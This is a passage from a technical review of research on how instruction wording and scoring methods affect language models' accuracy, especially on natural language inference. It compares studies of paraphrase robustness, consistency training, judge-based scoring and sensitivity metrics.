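The paper emphasises that familiar but wrong instructions did better than correct new ones. But the margin over the students' instructions was only 0.6 points, and the wrong instructions did better on only four of the seven tasks. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), a later conference version of the study, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% with the students' instructions and 52.2% with the wrong ones. The advantage of the most similar familiar instruction is better supported, at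 nearly four points for the larger model and three for the smaller.

Adding "not" to the instruction halved the larger model's average score, so the model usually responded to the negation. On the entailment task, however, it scored slightly higher with the negated instruction than with the original, as if it had ignored "not". T0++ similarly kept doing NLI when Webson and Pavlick asked it about grammar.

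### Larger models and better pretraining

There is only weak evidence that larger models cope better with new phrasings. In the conference version, the average loss falls from 3.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 2.2 at 11 billion and 1.5 at 20 billion. But the largest model has a different base model from the others, and the smaller sizes don't follow the trend. Across all the tasks, size explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the loss.

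Better pretraining did not reliably make models more robust to new instructions. Sun and colleagues tuned LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 on the same Alpaca data. Llama 2 was more accurate, but new instructions reduced its accuracy less than LLaMA's in three of six groups of tasks and more in the other three.

### Distance from the nearest familiar instruction

Sun and colleagues suspected that MMLU suffered little because the students' instructions for it resembled those in the tuning data. To test this, they compared the model's internal state after reading different instructions. They recorded the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer as it produced the first piece of its answer, and calculated:

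distance of a new instruction = smallest ‖h(new) − h(familiar)‖

Here h is the list of numbers, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the average distances and losses were as follows:

| Tasks | Distance | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| BIG-bench, yes or no | 25.3 | 2.0 |
| BIG-bench, several categories | 26.1 | 2.8 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 |

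The four groups of tasks fall in the predicted order, but four is a small sample. In a wider comparison, each extra unit of distance was associated with a further loss of about 0.2%, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. The second-to-last layer is close to the output, so its state largely reflects the answer the model is about to give. Two instructions may be far apart there because they lead to different answers. Distance would then partly measure the same sensitivity it is meant to explain.

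### A penalty for disagreeing with a paraphrase

If equivalent instructions produce different outputs, one remedy is to penalise the difference in training. Sun and colleagues first took about 1,000 items from each model's tuning data and had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions. They then placed ten trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training adjusts only these vectors, to reduce the following loss:

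L = (1 − λ) × L_CE + λ × L_KL

L_KL = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(ŷᵢⱼ ‖ ŷᵣⱼ)

L_CE is the usual loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. L_KL is the consistency penalty, which compares the model's probabilities ŷ under each paraphrase *i* with those under the original instruction *r*, at each position *j* in the answer. N is the number of versions of the instruction, including the original. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.8, so the penalty has four times the weight of the usual loss.

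The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(word) × log(p(word) ÷ q(word))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30 under the original instruction. A paraphrase that makes them equally likely adds a penalty of 0.09, and one that lowers "yes" to 0.20 adds 0.53. The penalty is zero if both wordings produce the same probabilities, even when those favor the wrong answer, so training still needs the usual loss.

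| Model | Tasks | Familiar, before | after | New, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | MMLU | 48.1 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| | BIG-bench | 56.1 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | MMLU | 41.9 | 42.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| | BIG-bench | 47.6 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 46.6 |

Scores with new instructions rose by 0.4 to 3.7 points. On BIG-bench, the disadvantage of new instructions fell from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. The penalty seems to be responsible for the gains, because a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised scores by at most 0.3 points. Updating all of Flan-T5's weights on the paraphrases lowered its scores by 7 to 10 points, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned in earlier training.

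Training a model to give the same answer to paraphrased instructions doesn't teach it to distinguish instructions with opposite meanings. After this training, Flan-T5's accuracy on instructions containing "not", where a lower score is better, fell only from 48.3% to 47.1%. It fell to 43.0% when Sun and colleagues instead trained the model to respond differently to opposite instructions.

### The same sentences presented as two tasks

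Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, kept the test sentences fixed and changed the task. The sentences came from four datasets about how two things mentioned in a sentence, such as a person and an organisation, are related. In one version, models chose a label such as "per:employee_of" from a list, a task that Ni and colleagues treat as absent from the tuning data. In the other, models answered a multiple-choice question, a familiar type of task, about which option "can be inferred" from the sentence. Each option was a statement such as "X is the employee of Y", so this version was close to entailment.

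Six models, including Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca, were tested on both versions, each worded four ways. Scores were lower on the unfamiliar task in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 24 points, and higher in the other six, by up to 15 points. Scores also varied more across wordings of the unfamiliar task than of the familiar one in 11 of 12 comparisons for Flan-T5 and T0++, but in only 4 of 12 for the three other models.

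This is only indirect evidence that familiarity matters. Ni and colleagues changed the answer options as well as the instruction, and a code such as "per:employee_of" is harder to interpret than a sentence. They also wrote new wordings for both versions, so they compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one rather than familiar phrasings with new ones.

### Training on one wording or several

A more controlled test is to train the same model twice, once with a single wording for each task and once with several. In the University of Potsdam master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) did this with two Llama and two Qwen models that had no earlier instruction tuning. The training data covered 48 datasets, with templates from PromptSource. The scores below measure how much each written answer overlaps with the correct one on new examples of the training tasks. "Worst"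 and "best" refer to each dataset's worst and best templates.

| Model | One wording, worst | best | Several wordings, worst | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 47.2 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 49.0 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.9 | 69.3 | 51.9 | 70.1 |

A model trained on one wording of a task did much worse with some of the other wordings. Different answer words can't explain the drop, because all the templates compared for a dataset had the same correct answers. The models trained on several wordings also received more training steps, which may be why even their best scores were higher. But their worst scores rose far more than their best ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Sadrieh suspects that the larger Qwen benefited less because its output layer was left out of the training.

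Sadrieh included no NLI in the training tasks, then tested on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. Five were NLI datasets (RTE, CB and the three rounds of ANLI), and six covered word meaning, pronouns and common sense. Training on several wordings instead of one raised the average score on the 11 datasets by only 1 to 4 points.

Sadrieh also developed two training methods intended to make answers more consistent. Both calculate each wording's changes to the model's parameters separately, because different wordings can push the same parameter in opposite directions. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of changes for each wording. For each parameter, it then determines whether the increases or the decreases have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Prompt-DARE discards 20% of the changes at random instead.

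The next table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on several wordings and with a consistency penalty similar to Sun and colleagues'. The last column shows the variance of a single example's score across templates, counting only examples that the model solves with at least one template. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, an example solved with 13 of 15 templates would have a variance of 0.116, and one solved with 14 would have a variance of 0.062.

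| Model | Training | Average score | Best minus worst template | Variance per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Several wordings | 52.2 | 31.4 | 0.114 |
| | Consistency penalty | 52.1 | 26.0 | 0.124 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 29.0 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Several wordings | 54.8 | 19.6 | 0.124 |
| | Consistency penalty | 51.1 | 27.4 | 0.143 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 54.1 | 18.3 | 0.056 |
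| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Several wordings | 65.8 | 22.0 | 0.031 |
| | Consistency penalty | 65.5 | 15.5 | 0.022 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 64.3 | 19.9 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Several wordings | 59.9 | 28.3 | 0.033 |
| | Consistency penalty | 56.9 | 30.0 | 0.036 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 55.0 | 33.1 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance in the two small models but had little effect on the larger ones, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. The gap between the best and worst templates remained large under every method, averaging 34% of the mean score for the larger Llama and 57% for the smaller one.

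The consistency penalty worked best of the three for the larger Llama but poorly for both Qwen models. In the smaller Llama, it made the outputs for different wordings more alike on the training tasks but not on new ones. Sun and colleagues saw gains on tasks outside the tuning data, but they trained only a soft prompt and started from models that already followed instructions.

How well Prompt-TIES works also depends on the scoring. With rank scoring, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 in the smaller Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 in the smaller Qwen. Sadrieh argues that rank scoring hides differences because capable models reach its ceiling, but the smaller Llama's average accuracy was just 49%. Perhaps the method mainly changed how the models write their answers, not which answers they assign the highest probability.

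### GPT-3.5's unknown training instructions

Sadrieh's comparison is good evidence that training small open models on one wording of a task makes them less reliable on other wordings. Released models that have already learned many wordings usually lose a few points on wordings they weren't trained on. On the task closest to NLI, the loss ranged from nothing for Flan-T5 and T0++ to more than 30 points for Alpaca.

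Among the GPT-3.5 models, the choice among the three Fudan prompts affected accuracy on MNLI much less for text-davinci-003 than for text-davinci-002. OpenAI may have tuned text-davinci-003 on more varied instructions, but reinforcement learning or the way the Fudan group selected its prompts could also explain the difference. Some of the group's candidate prompts came from PromptSource, which also supplied T0's training templates, but GPT-3.5's tuning data may or may not have included them. A high score with a prompt doesn't show that the model saw it in training, since the prompt may work well because it is clear.

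Alpaca's developers used text-davinci-003 to generate its training data. That data shows how text-davinci-003 responded to instructions, but not which instructions OpenAI had used to tune it, so Alpaca is not a useful substitute. Only OpenAI could check directly which NLI prompts appear in its tuning data.

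## How much of the variation comes from the scoring

Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method made small models' written answers much more stable but had little effect under rank scoring, so an estimate of prompt sensitivity can depend on how researchers score the output. Hua and colleagues go further, arguing that much of the sensitivity reported in the literature comes from rank scoring and rigid answer matching, which penalise a model when a new prompt leads it to word a correct answer differently.

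### Twelve templates scored in two ways

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, none of which is an NLI dataset. Three are multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond. In the other three, models write their own answers to mathematics problems (MATH), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about stories (NarrativeQA).

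They had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts and used 12 templates per benchmark, without selecting them for performance. Some of the multiple-choice templates label the options with letters and others use numbers. Several also specify the wording of the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

The researchers first scored the answers conventionally, using rank scoring for the multiple-choice tests (open models only), word overlap for NarrativeQA, and a program that recognises equivalent formulas for MATH. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each question, the correct answer and the tested model's written answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched.

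Under rank scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the deviation was 0.5 points around a mean of 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve scores that far apart would have a deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each row compares the same models under both methods.

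| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.) Hua and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 for OpenbookQA and 0.90 for GPQA Diamond when answers were judged, but those include the three commercial models, which are probably easy to rank above the open ones. Among the four open models, the order on GPQA Diamond still depended a good deal on the template.

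The MATH result suggests that a judge isn't essential, since a program that accepts every correct form of an answer produced equally stable rankings. The results also don't depend on recent progress in the models. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge reduced the deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

For the multiple-choice tests, however, the two methods differ in what they score as well as in how strictly they treat wording. Rank scoring compares the options' probabilities before the model has written anything, while the judge reads a finished answer. If a template tells the model to begin with "I have chosen option", the model is unlikely to start with a letter, so the small probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point may mean little. Gemma 2's results therefore show that rank scoring can be a bad guide to what a model would write.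 They don't show that Gemma 2 had been giving correct answers in unexpected words, because it gave no written answers under rank scoring.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark written answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under every template or wrong under every template, which they take as evidence that templates matter little. For the other 27%, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 12% on SimpleQA and 48% on GPQA Diamond. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring cannot explain the differences. The judge removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still changed, and those changes largely cancelled out in the average.

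### A correct NLI answer in other words

Suppose the premise is that two dogs are running through a field and the hypothesis is that the pets are sitting on a couch. One prompt tells the model to answer entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the model replies "Contradiction." Another prompt asks how the second sentence relates to the first, and the model replies "They can't both be true." Both replies are correct, but a program that looks for the word "contradiction" marks the second one wrong.

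Suppose the model judges 70 of 100 pairs correctly with each prompt, but with the second prompt it leaves out the label word in 20 of its correct replies. The scoring program reports 70% for the first prompt and 50% for the second. A person or a good judge would report 70% for both, so the whole 20-point gap comes from the scoring.

Most NLI prompts list three permitted answers, which makes such replies less common than they are for questions about a story. They still occur, and they are the most likely reason why adding "please" to a bare prompt lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's SNLI score so much.

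Unreadable answers don't easily explain other NLI results. In Salinas and Morstatter's test, asking ChatGPT for a Python list changed almost a third of its labels. If most of the new answers had been unreadable, and about half of the labels they replaced had been correct, accuracy would have fallen by roughly 15 points. It fell by two, so ChatGPT must mostly have switched from one readable label to another.

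Liusie and colleagues came closest to testing rank scoring on NLI. When they reweighted the label words, Flan-T5's spread nearly disappeared on Amazon reviews but fell by only about a third on SNLI. This fits Hua and colleagues' claim well for reviews but only partly for NLI.

### What a judge can hide

A judge may also accept answers that it should reject. Suppose a model replies "The first sentence doesn't support the second" to both the puppies pair, which is neutral, and the couch pair, which is a contradiction. The reply is true of both pairs, so a judge given the correct labels might accept it as "neutral" for the first and "contradiction" for the second. The model would then get full marks without having told the two labels apart. If one prompt encourages this vague reply and another forces a choice, the judge's scores would hide a real difference between the prompts.

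Hua and colleagues give their judge the correct answer, which is reasonable for a question with a definite answer such as a name or number. For NLI, it would be safer to have the judge assign the reply to one of the three labels, or to "unclear", before comparing the result with the correct label.

The judge's verdicts can also depend on its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times under each of two judging prompts. GPT-4o-mini's most frequent choice was the same under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. The prompts differed in more than wording, since one also asked for step-by-step judgement, and ten questions is a very small sample. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for this kind of sensitivity.

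Comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier than choosing between two responses. On the easier task, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67). The choice of judge mattered in one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to ARC-Challenge. Their scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the templates when Gemini judged them, and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did.

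### Measuring changes answer by answer

Average accuracy hides changes that cancel out, so some researchers compare the answers to each item separately. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, have a model rewrite the task description to make 30 versions and calculate how often each label comes up for a given item. Write p(c) for the share of the versions that produce label c, and C for the number of labels. Their sensitivity measure is

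sensitivity = −Σ p(c) × log p(c) ÷ log C

It is 0 if all versions produce the same label and 1 if they produce all labels equally often. They pair it with a measure of whether rewording affects similar items in the same way. For two items with the same correct label, whose label shares are p and q,

consistency = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

and they average this over all such pairs of items.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use a simpler formula:

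sensitivity = 1 − (number of times the most frequent answer occurs ÷ number of answers)

They alter the test sentences and leave the instruction alone, so their experiment measures input robustness, but the formula works for changed prompts too.

PromptSensiScore, from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compares correctness. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the answer under prompt i is right and 0 if it is wrong. For one item,

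PromptSensiScore = Σ |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| ÷ number of pairs of prompts

where the sum runs over all pairs of prompts. The score for a dataset is the average over its items, and Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust if this is below 0.1.

The table shows the formulas applied to invented answers under four prompts. The premise is the one about two dogs running through a field. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

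| Hypothesis | Correct | Answers | Errica's sensitivity | Lu's formula | PromptSensiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors | E | E, E, E, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick | N | N, N, N, E | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The pets are sitting on a couch | C | N, N, E, E | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The field is empty | C | N, N, N, N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

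PromptSensiScore misses the changes in the couch row because every answer is wrong, so a model with low accuracy can look robust. It also requires correct labels. The two other sensitivity measures don't require them, but they give the last row a perfect score even though the model is wrong every time. The consistency of the couch and empty-field rows is 0.5, because half of the couch answers would have to change for the two rows to match. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would have perfect consistency and no sensitivity.

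None of these measures shows which label gained from a new wording, or whether the wording changed the question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports, in a study of 50 open models, that measures based on answers also miss changes in how parts of the input combine to produce a model's output score. Small prompt changes can greatly alter these combinations even when the final answer stays the same.

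### Sensitivity on RTE and CB

Errica and colleagues included RTE and CB in their tests, which compared a plain prompt with one that describes each label and one that adds a solved example per label. The table gives the results for two open models as micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each item gets exactly one label.

| Model | Prompt | CB, sensitivity | CB, score | RTE, sensitivity | RTE, score |
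|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Plain | 0.018 | 92.0 | 0.157 | 56.9 |
| | Descriptions | 0.016 | 92.4 | 0.213 | 50.9 |
| | Examples | 0.014 | 93.6 | 0.048 | 81.8 |
| Mixtral | Plain | 0.203 | 67.2 | 0.195 | 81.4 |
| | Descriptions | 0.013 | 78.8 | 0.176 | 75.6 |
| | Examples | 0.017 | 65.2 | 0.046 | 84.7 |

These sensitivities reflect fewer changed answers than readers might expect. With two labels, an item has a sensitivity of 0.21 if just one of its 30 answers differs from the rest. A dataset average of 0.157 could mean that rewording rarely changes any answer, or that it often changes the answers to a few items. On CB, Llama 3 was most sensitive on neutral items.

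Llama 3 did much worse on RTE than on CB, and the rewordings may be part of the reason. The original instruction groups contradiction with neutral, as RTE does, but several of the rewordings written by Llama 3 ask for three separate labels. One asks whether the two texts "contradict each other, or remain unrelated", although many neutral pairs are clearly related. Solved examples reduced Llama 3's sensitivity by more than two-thirds and raised its score by 25 points, perhaps because they showed which two answers were allowed. Some of the sensitivity measured on RTE therefore comes from rewordings that changed the task.

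Lu and colleagues suggest using sensitivity to estimate which prompts are accurate when no correct labels are available. They tested six models, including text-davinci-003, on tasks that included MNLI and RTE. Across combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.88. The correlation weakened to −0.55 with greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most probable next token.

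The first figure may overstate how useful the method is, because the combinations include two prompts that give away the correct answer, which makes most models both accurate and stable. The relationship can also reverse when choosing between particular prompts. On RTE, text-davinci-003 scored 75.1% with an instruction written by a language model and 69.3% with one written by people, but its sensitivity was also higher with the model-written instruction (0.160 against 0.138). Choosing the less sensitive prompt would have lowered accuracy by nearly six points.

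Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measured how often paraphrasing a base prompt changed a model's answer. One of their tasks, deciding whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, resembles NLI. Across their tasks, higher accuracy did not guarantee fewer changed answers. When they chose prompts for both accuracy and stability, fewer answers changed, though accuracy sometimes fell modestly.

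### Rankings across hundreds of paraphrases

If wording affected all models equally, a benchmark with a single prompt could still rank them correctly. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had gpt-3.5-turbo paraphrase the instruction and removed the bad paraphrases by hand, leaving about 175 to 240 per task. For the other 14, they used the students' instructions from Sun and colleagues' study.

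To compare rankings, they used Kendall's W. With m prompts and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks over all the prompts and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

If two prompts rank three models identically, the models' rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and Kendall's W is 1. If one prompt reverses the other's order, all three rank sums are 4, and W is 0.

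On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. In one of these, a version of T0 ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with a paraphrase of it.

No task in the study comes from a standard NLI dataset, but VitaminC, a fact-checking task close to NLI, had one of the steadiest model rankings, with a W of 0.89. The scores may still have varied. Alpaca was already behind the other models on this task, so the large drop that Sun and colleagues found for it could leave its rank unchanged.

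Hua and colleagues' objection applies to Mizrahi and colleagues' results on the harder tasks, which were scored by exact matching. It probably also applies to the simple tasks, which have their own scoring program. When asked which of two words is longer, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 4% with one prompt and 70% when the same prompt had quotation marks around the words. Random choice would score about 50%, so the program probably failed to read most of the replies to the first prompt.

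### Reporting over many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues propose reporting several figures instead of a score from one prompt:

MaxP = accuracy with the best prompt

AvgP = average accuracy over all prompts

combined score = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

MaxP is the more useful score for a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it, if new test items confirm the choice, and AvgP for a company releasing a model to people who will write their own prompts. The two scores can differ widely. On the rhyming task, Falcon had a MaxP of 0.74 but an AvgP of 0.17, for a combined score of 0.32. The Fudan group kept only its three best prompts for each dataset, so its averages for GPT-3.5 are closer to MaxP than to AvgP.

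The main drawback is the number of answers required. Mizrahi and colleagues collected about 6.5 million, even though they tested each paraphrase on only 100 items. They estimated that running everything on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. For NLI, testing 12 prompts on all 9,815 pairs in matched MNLI requires 117,780 answers per model.

The average score across prompts (AvgP) can be estimated without running every prompt on every test item. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase of the prompt for each item, and repeated this 20 times. A single run takes no more answers than using one prompt throughout, and it estimates AvgP but does not show how much scores differ between prompts.

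To find the best prompt, they tried all the paraphrases on ten items, the best 100 on ten more and the best ten on the rest. With 175 paraphrases and 100 items, that would take 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. FormatSpread uses a similar method to reduce the number of answers it needs when searching for the best and worst layouts. Some researchers now use far fewer prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for example, uses five variants per task.

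Mizrahi and colleagues also found that leaving the bad paraphrases in hardly changed the rankings, and suggested that automatic paraphrases don't need to be checked by hand. This seems risky for NLI, because an automatic paraphrase can easily turn "is probably true" into "must be true", or two labels into three, as happened with Errica and colleagues' rewordings of RTE. The rankings might stay the same despite such changes, but the spread would no longer measure a response to wording alone.

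### The size of the effect in recent models

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (July 2026) compared seven kinds of prompt change in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on objective questions, which have a correct answer, and on belief-style questions about politics and values. Every prompt required the model to choose one labelled option. They measured the share of prompt variants that produce the most frequent answer, which is one minus Lu and colleagues' sensitivity.

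| Change | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Paraphrasing an instruction changed about 6% of the answers to objective questions and 11% of those to belief-style questions. Changing how the options appeared had larger effects. Kamal and colleagues converted substituted labels back to the original options before comparing answers, so the different symbols themselves don't account for the 0.827.

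The figure for option order, 0.485, is suspiciously low. The most frequent answer to a question occurs at least as often as the correct one, so average accuracy can't be higher than this measure. The models would therefore have answered fewer than half of the objective questions correctly when the options were reordered, which is surprising on tests that include ARC. If the scoring program compared the letters instead of the options themselves, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent whenever that option's letter changed. This would be another effect of scoring, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

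NLI falls between the two kinds of question. Each pair has an official label, but people disagree about many pairs for good reasons. Perhaps the disputed pairs behave more like belief-style questions, but Kamal and colleagues did not test NLI.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) reports smaller effects for GPT-3.5. The study reworded 100 multiple-choice medical questions, so its results concern robustness to changes in the input. The share of valid responses was 99.2% with the original questions, 96.1% after changes of vocabulary and 94.2% after changes of sentence structure. The meaning of "valid" is unclear because the formula counts valid responses, but one of the study's examples treats a wrong diagnosis as a failure.

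In another of Alkaeed's examples, the prompt asked for JSON with a field named "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A program reading the "answer" field would find nothing and mark the correct diagnosis as wrong.

Rank scoring remains sensitive to wording in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording. In models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, this typically narrowed the gap between English and Spanish versions of the same tests. For natural language inference, the same method would score "neutral" by whichever paraphrase the model gives the highest probability, such as "maybe" or "it's unclear".

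However, judge models do not always produce stable rankings. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and has judge models score the descriptions. Across 15 pairs of prompt wordings, the correlation between the two model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Chance explains some of the differences, because each model wrote only ten responses per wording, but the lowest correlation is well below the 0.92 that Hua and colleagues found for judged answers on ARC-Challenge.

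In *CombEval* (2026), a set of counting problems, models were about as accurate on reworded problems as on the originals. But gpt-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem less often than they solved either version alone, so they got some problems right in the original wording and wrong after rewording. The newest and strongest models in the study were more consistent across the two versions.

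A single word can still have a very large effect on a recent model if it changes the role of the text that follows. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) placed a false answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 adopted it 95.6% of the time after the label "Instruction:" but only 11.4% of the time after "Example:". This suggests that someone testing NLI prompts should not treat "Premise:" and "Example:" as interchangeable. The difference isn't a failure to recognise a paraphrase, because an example is not an instruction.

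Direct measurements on NLI from 2025 and 2026 are few and mostly concern small models. They include Sadrieh's thesis, the SNLI experiment with instructions that stressed one answer, and the evaluation on Farsi NLI. None of these studies scored the same NLI answers with both a strict parser and a judge, so they can't show how much of the remaining variation Hua and colleagues' explanation would account for.

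## Proposed explanations and how far they have been tested

Strict scoring can't be the only reason that wording matters, because the students who marked written answers for Hua and colleagues also found questions that a model got right under some templates and wrong under others. A bias towards certain label words explains part of the effect, and phrasings absent from a model's training data may explain another part. Researchers have offered four further explanations, based on what models retain from training or on what happens inside them as they process a prompt. Only two of these, both from 2026, were meant to explain prompt sensitivity itself.

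### Remembered facts and word frequencies

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how far a model's NLI answers depend on what it learned in training instead of on the premise. They tested text-davinci-003 and two models without instruction tuning, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, pairs a short premise with a short hypothesis that names the same two things and differs only in the phrase linking them. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". They used pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that two phrases are similar.

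Researchers have found two biases in how language models judge entailment. Models with attestation bias tend to say that a hypothesis follows if they have memorized it as true, whatever the premise. Models with relative frequency bias tend to accept an entailment if the phrase in the premise is rarer than the phrase in the hypothesis. This second bias often leads to the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running.

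To separate memory from inference, McKenna and colleagues kept each hypothesis and both names but replaced the linking phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. In a hand check, 86.6% of the new premises did not entail the hypothesis, 9.6% did so by chance, and 3.8% were unclear, so "entailment" is usually the wrong answer in this test. The researchers also asked the model whether each hypothesis, shown on its own, was true, false or unknown.

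The table shows how often text-davinci-003 answered "entailment", in per cent.

| Premise | Instruction | Hypotheses the model called true | Other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Usual | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| Original | Ignore whether the statements are true | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| Random | Usual | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Random | Ignore whether the statements are true | 39.0 | 17.6 |

With a random premise and the usual instruction, the model wrongly answered "entailment" more than twice as often when it believed the hypothesis. The premise can't explain this difference, because it supports the hypothesis in neither group. Accidental entailments could produce the 22-point gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the believed hypotheses. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to make this mistake with hypotheses it believed, and PaLM 2.0 times, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

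Changing the names also had a large effect, although it leaves the entailments intact. Text-davinci-003 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55.3% with other well-known names. Judging from the published figures, it also wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailments with the original names, but only about 25% with other well-known names. One would expect both drops if familiar statements make the model more likely to answer "entailment" and the new names remove that effect.

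To test the frequency bias without access to the models' training data, the researchers estimated how common phrases were from Google's counts of phrases in books. With placeholders for names and random premises, text-davinci-003 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's as when it was more common.

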